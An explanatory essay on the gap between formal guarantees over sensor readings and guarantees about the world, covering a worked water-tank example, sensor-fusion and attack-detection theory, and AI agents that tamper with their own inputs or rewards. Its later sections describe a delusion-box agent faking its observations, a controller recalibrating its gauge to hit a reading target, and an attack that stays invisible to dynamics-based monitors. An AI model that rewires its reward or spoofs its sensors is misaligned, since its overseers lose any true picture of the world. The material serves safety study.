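# Formal guarantees over sensor readings and formal guarantees about the world

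## What a guarantee is about: readings, world states and the assumption between them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers want. The designers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should achieve but not how. They then look for a proof that every possible run satisfies the specification. Another program can usually check this proof line by line. Proof is appealing where a failure could kill someone, because testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try.

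When a program controls something physical, some of the symbols in the proof stand for sensor readings, which can differ from the actual state of the world.

An invented example is a water tank that overflows at 100 cm. A controller reads a gauge once a second and sets the inlet valve. Its only rule is to shut the valve if the reading is 86 cm or more and otherwise leave it open. The specification is that the reading always stays below 90 cm.

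To prove this, an engineer needs a premise about how the reading responds to the valve. Suppose the tank starts empty, and the reading rises by at most 3 cm a second while the inlet is open and does not rise while it is shut. If a reading is below 86, the next one is below 89; if it is 86 or more, the inlet shuts and the next one is no higher. So every reading stays below 89, and therefore below 90, however long the system runs.

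This proof gives a guarantee over readings, meaning that its conclusion mentions only the inputs, outputs and internal states of the system. The tank's owner cares about the world state, which here is the true water level. Connecting the two requires a sensor assumption, a statement of how readings relate to world states, such as "the gauge is within 5 cm of the true level". Under this assumption, a reading below 90 cm means the water is below 95 cm, so the tank does not overflow. The theorem with this assumption added is a guarantee about the world, because it mentions a world state and holds if its assumptions hold.

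If the gauge sticks at 60 while the tank is filling, the controller reads 60 every second and leaves the inlet open. The sensor assumption becomes false when the water passes 65, and some seconds later the water runs over the rim. The reading is 60 throughout, so the guarantee over readings is still true. Its premise also holds, because a reading that never changes never rises by more than 3 cm, and the proof contains no mistake.

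### Writing the assumption down

Engineers have for decades had notation for the assumption that links readings to world states. The best-known version is in *Functional documents for computer systems* (1995), by Parnas and Madey, who wanted software documents to be as exact as other engineers' drawings. They separate four kinds of variable. Monitored quantities (m) are things in the environment that the system should measure, and controlled quantities (c) are things it should influence. Inputs (i) and outputs (o) are the values in the computer's registers. Each variable is a whole history over time, and five relations connect them. *Documentation of requirements for computer systems* (van Schouwen, Parnas and Madey, 1993) illustrated the same approach on a water level monitoring system.

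| Relation | What it connects | For the invented tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAT | m and c, as nature allows | The level rises by at most 3 cm a second |
| IN | m and i, through the sensor | The number in the register is within 5 cm of the level |
| SOF | i and o, through the software | The output is "shut" whenever the input is 86 or more |
| OUT | o and c, through the actuator | The inlet is shut whenever the output is "shut" |
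| REQ | m and c, as the customer wants | The inlet is shut whenever the level is 91 cm or more |

The software is acceptable if the following holds for every m, i, o and c:

IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

The tank passes. If the level is 91 or more, the input is at least 86 by IN, so the output is "shut" by SOF and the inlet is shut by OUT. So if the inlet stays open at a check, the water is below 91, and one more second of filling leaves it below 94. This last step assumes that water enters only through the inlet, which is not in the table and could be false for a tank without a roof in a storm. Writing the argument out in full tends to reveal small omissions like this.

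REQ relates quantities in the environment to other quantities in the environment, so neither i nor o appears in it. The registers only connect the two sets of quantities. The programmer supplies SOF, and the people who write the requirements must supply the other four relations. IN is a relation rather than a function because instruments are imprecise. A true level of 80 may put any number from 75 to 85 in the register.

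The stuck gauge produces a pair such as (80, 60), which is not in IN. An implication with a false premise is true, so the condition then places no limit on the software. Parnas and Madey acknowledge this. In their view, when the relations that describe the devices fail, a device is broken and nobody can hold the software to the system requirements. This is a fair way to divide blame between the programmer and the supplier of the gauge, but the tank can still overflow. As a partial remedy, they suggest writing extra "fail-soft" versions of the condition, with a weaker IN and a weaker REQ, and demanding that the software satisfy all of them. For the tank, IN could admit a frozen gauge, and REQ could then require only that the inlet shut soon after the reading stops moving. This would cause needless shutdowns whenever the tank fills slowly. A gauge that drifts instead of freezing would need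 yet another version.

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave (1995) arrived at much the same structure by starting from what the customer wants. Their example in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* is a zoo turnstile. The customer wants the number of people who enter never to exceed the number of coins paid. The controlling computer receives a signal when someone pays a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when someone enters. It can also lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile connect these signals to entries. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, a rule about when to lock the barrier can guarantee what the customer wants, even though the computer can't detect people entering.

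They strictly separate two kinds of sentence. Optative sentences express what the customer wants the machine to bring about. Indicative sentences describe what the environment does regardless of the machine, and observation could refute them. For example, two pushes in a row without an entry between them would refute the claim that pushes and entries alternate. They left out of the indicative description any turnstile behaviour they did not know, such as how it responds to two lock signals in a row.

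The general form followed in their paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), whose definitions a course page, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, reproduces. A requirement (R) is an optative statement of what the customer desires. Domain knowledge (K) is a set of relevant indicative statements. A specification (S) is an optative statement that programmers can implement directly. The work is complete when K and S together entail R, in symbols K, S ⊢ R. For the tank:

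- K: the gauge is within 5 cm of the level; the valve obeys its commands; water enters only through the inlet and raises the level by at most 3 cm a second; the tank starts empty.
- S: shut the inlet whenever the reading is 86 cm or more.
- R: the water never reaches 100 cm.

The derivation above puts the water below 94 cm. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, "the reading stays below 90 cm" would not count as a specification, because a specification may constrain only what the machine controls directly, and here that is the valve, not the gauge. This apparent safety property is neither what the owner wants nor what the programmer can implement. Zave sums up the 1997 paper by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements, which is strongly put but about right for the tank.

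### How much the gap matters

The philosophical argument about this gap is older than either notation. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, set it out in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The paper begins with October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising moon had reflected the station's radar signals. People at the threat-assessment conference doubted that it was an attack, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

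Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Every program rests on a model that keeps some details of the world and drops the rest. Mathematical logic treats the relation between program and model well, but for the relation between model and world, Smith says, "we have no theory". A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification written in the terms of the same model, so Smith would call it a proof of "relative consistency". The program at Thule could have matched its specification perfectly and still raised the alarm, because the designers' model left out the moon. On this account, simulation does not help either, because it also runs on the model.

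A specification can also fail to capture what was intended when no sensor is involved. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which is useless even though the proof that the program meets its specification is valid. If the specification forbids 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that the whole field rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and knowledge of physical causes is always uncertain. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". In the tank, this doubt applies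 to the chip that executes the rule and not to the gauge, since no proof about "shut at 86" can rule out a faulty memory cell.

The article drew a large and angry response, which the logician Jon Barwise reviewed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued against the article that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies a useful connection between the two would have to reject physics too. Dobson and Randell thought that researchers in the field had oversold their work and that Fetzer had misunderstood the purpose of the proofs. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

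Barwise answers that all applied mathematics is conditional. A theorem about a bridge or an orbit holds of the real thing if the axioms are true of it, or if the model fits closely enough. Usually nobody can prove that this condition is met, but people can have excellent evidence that it is. For computers the evidence is better than average, because people built them and know how they work. Later writers have made similar replies. In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle rejects the impossibility claim by distinguishing "code", which produces signals in a device, from a "program", which is a mathematical object.

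This seems a sufficient answer to Fetzer, whose argument would count equally against every calculation in engineering. It is a much weaker answer to Smith, and Barwise concedes this by separating the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system. Showing that a system is correct requires a reliable model of its environment and its users, including what the users believe and what they will try. Barwise thought this would be much harder than modelling the solar system.

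*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, distinguishes two specifications for a program that clears airplanes to land. The first relates the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the airplanes land safely. Proving this requires assumptions about the world: that the sensors locate the airplanes correctly, the radio works, pilots obey, the airplanes function, and no airplane is flying outside the system. Within a theory that contains those assumptions, safe landing is also provable, and one can try to prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second. McCarthy took his names for the two kinds of specification from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes commanding someone to act from getting them to act. *Elephant 2000* (McCarthy,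 1990), a proposal for a programming language, also gives them plainer names, input-output specifications and accomplishment specifications.

The guarantee is conditional, and the argument for wanting it anyway is that the condition is now written down. Nobody had to write "within 5 cm" until someone attempted the proof for the tank. Now that it is written, an inspector can ask for the calibration record. Smith concedes that attempting to prove a program correct forces its designers to spell out their model and brings many bugs to light. Thule shows the limit of this benefit. A proof there would have needed the premise that radar echoes of a certain kind come from missiles. Writing that premise down would have given people something to doubt, but it would not have told them that the moon could produce such echoes too.

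The same dispute has returned over AI. Some proposals would prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and responds to actions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, rightly objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough. The value of moving the problem depends on whether this new premise is easier to test than the system itself. That is true for a gauge, but not at present for a model of human biology, which one of the proposals that Hatfield-Dodds criticises would need.

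### Three questions to ask of any guarantee

Approaches to the problem differ a great deal in their mathematics, but the same questions sort them:

1. Which variables does the conclusion mention?
2. What assumption links those variables to the world?
3. What checks that assumption if the system can affect the sensor?

The repaired tank theorem's conclusion is about the water level, and the link is the 5 cm bound. The third question hardly arises, since the controller can move only a valve. Gauges still fail by themselves, though, and someone has to notice the fault. A second gauge can expose it if that gauge does not fail in the same way. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a petrol tank's gauge stuck and its independent high-level switch was inoperable, according to the British regulators' report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011). The gauging system also had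 an alarm for levels that did not move as intended, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the alarm was apparently not set up correctly for that tank.

Learned and self-modifying systems are harder to handle because both notations assume that the machine leaves its own sensor alone. Jackson and Zave count a sentence as domain knowledge only if it holds regardless of what the machine does. In the four-variable model, IN relates the level to the reading and does not include the output. If the tank controller can recalibrate the gauge and is trained to keep the reading below 90, it can meet that target by making the gauge show 60 as well as by shutting the valve, and recalibrating may be easier to learn. The "within 5 cm" assumption then depends on the controller's choices and is no longer a fact about the environment.

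This can happen without tampering. Suppose the gauge is accurate in still water but poor in foam, and fast filling makes foam. A controller that learns to fill fast will then often operate in conditions where the 5 cm bound fails. If a neural network instead estimates the level from a camera image, the sensor assumption is a claim about that network's errors on the images it will receive, and retraining the network can make the claim false. A system that rewrites its own code can replace the routine that converts voltage to centimetres, while the old proof still refers to the old routine. Adding a check on the gauge inside the same program is not enough, because the system can rewrite the check too.

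## Theory: when readings determine the state of the world

Readings settle a question about the world if the answer is the same in every state that could have produced them. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, turns this idea into a definition. Computer scientists took it up in the 1980s to reason about networks in which each machine has only part of the information. Most of them use the definition in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995).

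A run is one complete history of a system and its surroundings, and a point is one moment in a run. At every point the system has a local state, which contains whatever it has read and stored. The system cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. It knows a fact φ at a point if φ is true at every point that it cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, for a run r and a time m:

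K φ holds at (r, m) exactly when φ holds at every possible (r′, m′) with the same local state.

A system does not have to think for this definition of knowledge to apply, because an analyst ascribes the knowledge from outside. In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern extends the definition to robots and even to the wires in a digital circuit.

Suppose the tank controller's local state is just the latest gauge reading, and that reading is 60 cm. If the gauge is within 5 cm of the true level in every possible run, then the water is between 55 and 65 cm at every point with this reading, so the controller knows that the tank is not about to overflow. If we add runs in which the gauge can stick, a reading of 60 cm is compatible with water at the rim, and the controller loses that knowledge, although nothing about the controller or the gauge has changed. The assumption about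 the sensor is therefore part of the choice of which runs count as possible, which Fagin and colleagues leave to the designer or the analyst.

Their running example works the same way. A sender keeps sending one bit over an unreliable line until it receives an acknowledgement, and from then on it knows that the receiver has the bit. This follows only because they assume that lost messages are the only fault. If the line could also produce a false acknowledgement, the sender could not tell it from a real one and would not know whether the bit had arrived.

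Whatever a system knows in this sense is true if the actual run is one of the possible runs. Otherwise, "belief" is the better word. Another chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge* models belief using the real state of the world and a set of states the agent considers possible, which may not include the real one. The real state is missing from a controller's set when its gauge sticks and its designers did not allow for stuck gauges.

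The controller may never discover the mistake. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, discuss assumptions that are "internally knowledge consistent", which roughly means that nothing the machines will ever encounter contradicts them, whether or not they are true. One example is the assumption that the gauge stuck at 60 is accurate. An accurate gauge would also show a constant 60 if the supply pipe had run dry, so the controller may never get a reading that contradicts the assumption.

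### The basic limit

If a gauge reads 60 cm, the water could be at 60 cm with the gauge accurate, or at 70 cm with the gauge reading 10 cm low. Whatever the controller does with the inlet, the level changes by the same amount in both cases, so the readings stay identical unless the water overflows. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) defines two such states as indistinguishable if they produce the same measurements under every sequence of control actions.

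Any procedure that receives the readings, whether a monitor, a theorem prover or a neural network, gets the same input in both worlds and therefore gives the same output in both. (If it uses random numbers, it gives each output with the same probability in both.) If it outputs "the level is below 65", it is correct in the first world and wrong in the second. Proving that the procedure is never wrong therefore requires either withholding that output in both worlds or assuming that the second world does not occur. In general, a guarantee about the world needs an assumption that excludes every state that produces the same readings but makes the guarantee's conclusion false.

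If the tank is known to start empty, the gauge readings determine its level, because a gauge that reads 10 cm low would have shown −10 cm at the start. But this premise is itself about the world, and somebody has to look into the tank to check it.

An action can help distinguish two worlds that respond to it differently. If the tank had a drain, opening it would lower the reading on an accurate gauge but not on a stuck one, which would distinguish the stuck gauge from the dry pipe. Opening the drain would not distinguish the accurate gauge from the one that reads 10 cm low.

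Probabilities make the limit less severe but do not remove it. If records show that one gauge in a thousand sticks, an engineer can give the bad worlds a small probability and accept the risk. Halpern points out, though, that the right probability can depend on the opponent. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and looks at it. A bystander who bets against another bystander can give heads a probability of one half. Against the person who saw the coin, the bystander can say only that the probability is either 0 or 1. Similarly, a failure rate of one in a thousand describes gauges that break by themselves and does not apply to a gauge that a person or a program has reason to corrupt at a chosen moment.

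### Several gauges for one level

Adding gauges can exclude more bad states. If every gauge is accurate, the true level lies where their ranges overlap, and all other levels can be ruled out. Halpern and Moses call knowledge pooled in this way distributed knowledge. But a single faulty gauge can rule out the true level too, so the rule for combining readings must tolerate faults.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a method for bounding the true value of a quantity when some sensors are incorrect. Each of n sensors reports an interval, and a correct sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most f sensors are incorrect, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The method therefore reports the range between the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals.

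Suppose three gauges on a tank report water levels of 9 to 11, 10 to 12 and 14 to 16 cm, and at most one is faulty. The true level must lie in at least two of these ranges, so it is between 10 and 11 cm. This range is narrower than any single gauge's. The third gauge must be faulty, because its range includes no level between 10 and 11 cm.

If two gauges may be faulty (f = 2), the same readings no longer support this conclusion, because the third gauge could be the only good one, with the water at 15. The method then requires a level to lie in only one gauge's range, and it returns everything from 9 to 16. No gauge covers the levels between 12 and 14, but Marzullo fills such gaps so that the control program always receives a single interval.

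Readings can show that such an assumption allows for too few faults. Here no level lies in all three ranges, so at least one gauge is wrong. But readings can never put an upper limit on the number of faults, because every gauge could be wrong whatever the readings are, even if all three are identical.

The result contains the true value for any f below n, as long as the assumption holds. What gets worse as f grows is the width. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, summarises Marzullo's bounds:

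| Share of sensors that may be faulty | Width of the result | Fewest sensors if one may be faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a third | No wider than the interval of some working sensor | 4 |
| Less than half | No wider than the interval of some sensor, possibly a faulty one | 3 |
| Half or more | Can be wider than every sensor's interval | 2 |

Three gauges may not be enough. If two working gauges report 9 to 11 and 11 to 13, and a faulty one reports 0 to 100, the result is 9 to 13, twice as wide as either working gauge's range. If faulty sensors always signal their failure, the engineer can drop them, and one working sensor out of n is enough.

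When a sensor reports an interval, the designer may also have to refine the specification. Marzullo's example is a reaction vessel whose relief valve should be open exactly when the pressure exceeds a maximum. If the maximum lies inside the interval, no program can implement that rule. The designer has to choose between opening the valve when *some* pressure in the interval is too high and opening it when *every* pressure in the interval is. The first choice is right for preventing an explosion, although the valve will sometimes open needlessly. The second is right for a catalyst that must not enter at low pressure. Marzullo notes that nobody can automate this choice, since it refines what the designers want.

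The method also has a practical flaw. If the third gauge drifts from 14–16 to 12–14, the result jumps from 10–11 to 10–12 as soon as the gauge's lower end reaches 12, because two gauges then cover that value. Rushby warns that such jumps could pass through the controller to the machinery as a "thump". When f is 1, a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier takes the second-largest lower end and the second-smallest upper end. It returns 10–12 both before and after the drift, which avoids the jump but loses some precision.

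Rushby also used PVS, a program for writing and checking proofs, to prove that Marzullo's interval contains the true value. PVS checked everything in the file except two axioms, which it accepts without proof. One axiom is that a good sensor's interval contains the true value, and the other is that at most f sensors are faulty. The conclusion is about the world, and these axioms link it to the readings.

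### Sensors that measure different things

Gauges on one tank all measure the same quantity, but in most plants the sensors measure different things, and engineers infer the state partly from how the readings change. For example, the state of a cart rolling along a track at constant speed consists of its position and speed. A position sensor gives the position after one reading and the speed after two. A speed sensor never gives the position, however long it runs, because carts in different places with the same speed produce identical readings. Control engineers call a system observable if no two different starting states produce the same sequence of readings, so the cart is observable from a position sensor but not from a speed sensor.

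The general linear model is

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, and y is the list of readings from p sensors. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes how the readings depend on the state. The vector e(t) is what an attacker adds to the readings, with entries that are zero for uncorrupted sensors and can be any numbers for corrupted ones. Without an attacker, the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

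*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that a program can recover a system's state despite any q corrupted sensors, without knowing which ones they are, if and only if every two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the system stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

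The factor of two arises because two different states can produce the same readings when q sensors are corrupted. Suppose states a and b differ only in the readings of 2q sensors, which are divided into two groups of q. Suppose also that the first group shows what it would in state a, the second group shows what it would in state b, and the remaining sensors show what they would in either state. The true state could be a, with the second group corrupted by an attacker, or b, with the first group corrupted. Either case requires only q corrupted sensors, so no program can determine from the readings which state is the true one.

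If instead a and b differ on more than 2q sensors, each of those sensors must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. One case then requires more than q corrupted sensors, which the assumption rules out. The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, which are used to repair damaged messages. Two code words must differ in more than 2q places for a receiver to correct q errors.

Nobody can therefore recover the state in general once half the sensors are corrupt. Even an uncorrupted majority does not guarantee recovery. With two position sensors and two speed sensors, the cart cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor, because removing both position sensors leaves the position undetermined. If the position sensors disagree, the speed sensors cannot show which one is right. With three position sensors and one speed sensor, the cart tolerates one corrupted sensor, because at least one position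 sensor remains after any two sensors are removed.

Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all matrices A and C the tolerance reaches its maximum, the largest whole number below p/2. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and engineers build a sensor to respond to one quantity and ignore the rest, which fills C with zeros. A real system can therefore be an exception, as is the cart with two sensors of each kind.

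They also found that changing how the system moves is a partial remedy. If a local controller keeps pulling the cart towards a fixed spot, the cart's speed depends on its position, so a speed sensor reveals the position too. The cart with two sensors of each kind would then tolerate one corrupted sensor. But in their scenario the local controller needs readings that nobody can corrupt, for example over a wired connection, and the attacks affect only the channel to a supervisor further away.

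After n readings from each sensor, further readings cannot raise the number of corrupted sensors that the system tolerates. A controller also cannot avoid this limit by keeping the plant stable without working out its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any controller can use the sensor readings to stabilise the system under these attacks, then a program can also recover the state from those readings.

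Recovery can require a lot of computation even where it is possible. The best method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the data, which is an NP-hard problem, so no fast general algorithm is known. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a convex optimisation problem, which can be solved quickly but gives the right answer only under a stricter condition. Among later papers, *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) adds noise to the model, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* extends the observability condition to nonlinear systems.

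### Attacks that no monitor can detect

An operator might settle for an alarm when something is wrong, without learning the true state. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when even this is impossible. Their attacker can change both the readings and the physical process. An attack is undetectable if it produces exactly the readings that normal operation would produce from some possible starting state. This is again indistinguishability, here between a world under attack and one that is not.

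A monitor that checks each set of readings in isolation misses every attack on the physical process itself, because the plant could also have reached the altered state without an attack. A monitor with a model of the dynamics detects much more. For example, it can raise an alarm if the water level falls faster than the outlet allows. To evade it, an attacker must keep the readings consistent with the dynamics at every instant. This is possible exactly when the system has what control theorists call an invariant zero, meaning that some attack can move the state while its total effect on the readings stays at zero.

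A thief achieves this on the tank by draining 2 cm of water a second and adding 2 cm a second to the gauge's signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed such an attack on a standard model of a municipal water network. It steals water from a reservoir without leaving a trace in the measurements.

A monitor can also inject test signals. In a linear system, the response to the test adds to the response to the attack, so an attack that was undetectable before the test remains undetectable during it, even if the attacker does not know the signal. Test signals do expose an attacker who replays old recordings, but replay is not the hardest attack to detect. Every attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and noise can also conceal some attacks that would otherwise be detectable.

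The same factor of two relates identifying an attack to detecting one. Some attack on k components makes it impossible to identify them if and only if some attack on at most 2k components is undetectable. If a tank has two gauges, an attack on both can go unnoticed. An attack on one makes the readings disagree, but there is no way to tell which gauge is wrong.

The attacker in these theorems knows the plant's parameters and full state and has unlimited computing power. The theorems limit what an engineer can guarantee, but they do not predict how often real attacks succeed, because most intruders know far less.

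### Where the number of bad sensors comes from

All of these results take f or q as given, which is their weakest point. Fawzi and colleagues say openly that they assume nothing about the attacker except the number of components under attack, though they also assume that the set of corrupted components stays the same throughout, reasoning that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. Marzullo allows sensors to fail and recover, but then f must cover every sensor that fails at any time while the program collects one round of readings.

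Engineers usually justify a small f by assuming that sensors fail independently. Marzullo's procedure calls for sensors that "fail independently". In an invented example, each of three gauges fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more gauges fail together about 3 times in a million. If a shared cause, such as foam, also misleads all three with probability 1 in 10,000, the risk rises to about 103 in a million. Using five gauges instead of three would cut the risk of a majority failing independently to about 1 in 100 million, but the risk from the shared cause would stay at 100 in a million.

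Shared causes are common because designers prefer identical parts, which are easier to compare and maintain. Elmenreich (2008) gives the example of infrared distance sensors, where ambient light that disturbs one will disturb every other sensor of the same type. In the tank, three such sensors could all report 9 to 11 cm when the water is at 15 cm. Marzullo's method would then return 9 to 11 cm, and because the sensors agree perfectly, this wrong answer would look more reliable than the correct one in the example above.

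Elmenreich recommends mixing sensor types whose errors are independent. Marzullo's framework allows this because a sensor need not measure the quantity of interest directly. For example, a pressure reading can be converted to a gas's temperature using the gas law. But each conversion adds an assumption about the world. Sensors of different designs can also fail at the same time. At Buncefield, neither the gauge nor the high-level switch was working when the tank overflowed.

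Independence is harder to argue for with learned sensors. Three cameras that feed copies of one neural network count as three sensors, but an image feature that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Training separate networks on the same data may not help much, because they can learn the same mistakes. Learned sensors also have no equivalent of a calibration certificate for the interval. An error rate measured on test images is an average over those images, whereas Marzullo's axiom requires a good sensor's interval to contain the true value every time.

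The system under control can also be the shared cause. If one program can write to every sensor channel, q equals p and none of these theorems gives any guarantee. If it can reach only some channels, and the designers know which, they can ignore those channels and recover the state as long as the system is observable from the others. The factor of two in the 2q condition is needed only when the designers don't know which sensors are bad. For a program that can alter its own sensors, a list of the channels it cannot reach is therefore more useful than an estimate of how many it will corrupt. An engineer can check such a list by inspecting wires and permissions, although the program may still influence an unreachable sensor through the physical world, as the controller does when it fills the tank fast enough to make foam.

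## Theory: goals defined over observations and goals defined over the environment

In the theorems so far, a fault or an outside attacker corrupts the sensors. An agent pursuing a goal can have its own reason to corrupt the sensors, depending on how its designers wrote the goal. "Keep the reading below 90 cm" is a goal defined over observations, while "keep the water below 90 cm" is a goal defined over the environment.

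Theorists usually express a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train agents, the number is a reward that the agent receives as part of its input.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what an agent would do if it could edit its own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation oᵉ, and a "delusion box", which converts oᵉ into the observation o that the agent receives. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program d for the box to run, so that o = d(oᵉ). At first, the box passes each observation through unchanged.

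Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. The agents have to discover the box by exploring. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

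| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
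| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it does not, so it expects at least P(DB). If it does not try, it gets r̄ when the box exists and at best 1 when it does not, so it expects at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB). Trying is certainly better when

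P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent with an honest average of 0.5 will use the box by the time P(DB) passes 0.67, and one with an average of 0.9 will use it by the time P(DB) passes 0.91. These thresholds are upper limits because the derivation assumes that the agent could lose everything by trying a box that does not exist. If it would lose nothing by trying, any probability above zero is enough for it to use the box.

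The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success with every step of delay. If faking takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, it will use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box because observations it writes itself contain no information about the inner environment. But few owners want an agent that only collects information.

Ring and Orseau give "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the version that has to learn it to behave similarly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally proves that a reward-maximising agent will rewire its reward whenever it can. The proof assumes that the rewired reward exceeds every genuine one, and this assumption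 is already most of the conclusion.

This behaviour is often called wireheading, after rats that neglected eating to send current into their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from exploiting a reward that is badly chosen but still measures what its designers built it to measure. Wireheading also occurs in practice. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents wireheaded even a signal with a provable cap on its total.

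A reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it can still observe the world, and it may need to act there too. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can change the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent behaves, under certain conditions, exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. They also note that a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, could still use the delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs.

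The same problem can arise without rewards. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a view from neuroscience in which an agent's goals are a probability distribution g over observations. This is equivalent to giving the agent a utility function that sums log g(x) over its observations x. An agent that maximises this sum could also use a delusion box to show itself the observations that g makes most likely.

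### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different kind of goal. He writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, and would avoid anything that made the model wrong about them. An agent could work the same way by first inferring a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computing utility from the state of that model:

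u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Here h is the agent's history, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model.

In one of his two examples, the environment contains a single bit that keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the bit one step ahead. It can normally see the bit, but it can also overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting, its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. The agent can tell the real bit from the overwritten one because the old value comes back when it stops overwriting, which means something other than the observation must have stored it.

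The agent protects its observations because it needs them to estimate the hidden state. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without further observations. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves.

One difficulty is that the agent's model must be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler failures than wireheading. His example is that if he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good reply for errors that show up in later observations. But two models can predict every reading equally well and still disagree about the water level, as with the gauge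 that reads 10 cm low. The agent's utility then depends on which model it chooses. Hibbard's agent chooses partly by simplicity, and the simpler model is probably the one in which the gauge is accurate.

The other difficulty is finding which parts of the model correspond to the things the designers care about. Designers write the goal before the agent has learned anything, so they have to describe those things in advance and hope the description matches something in the model. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do this, and accepts that it may find no match or several. If the designers know nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a goal.

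### Ontological crises

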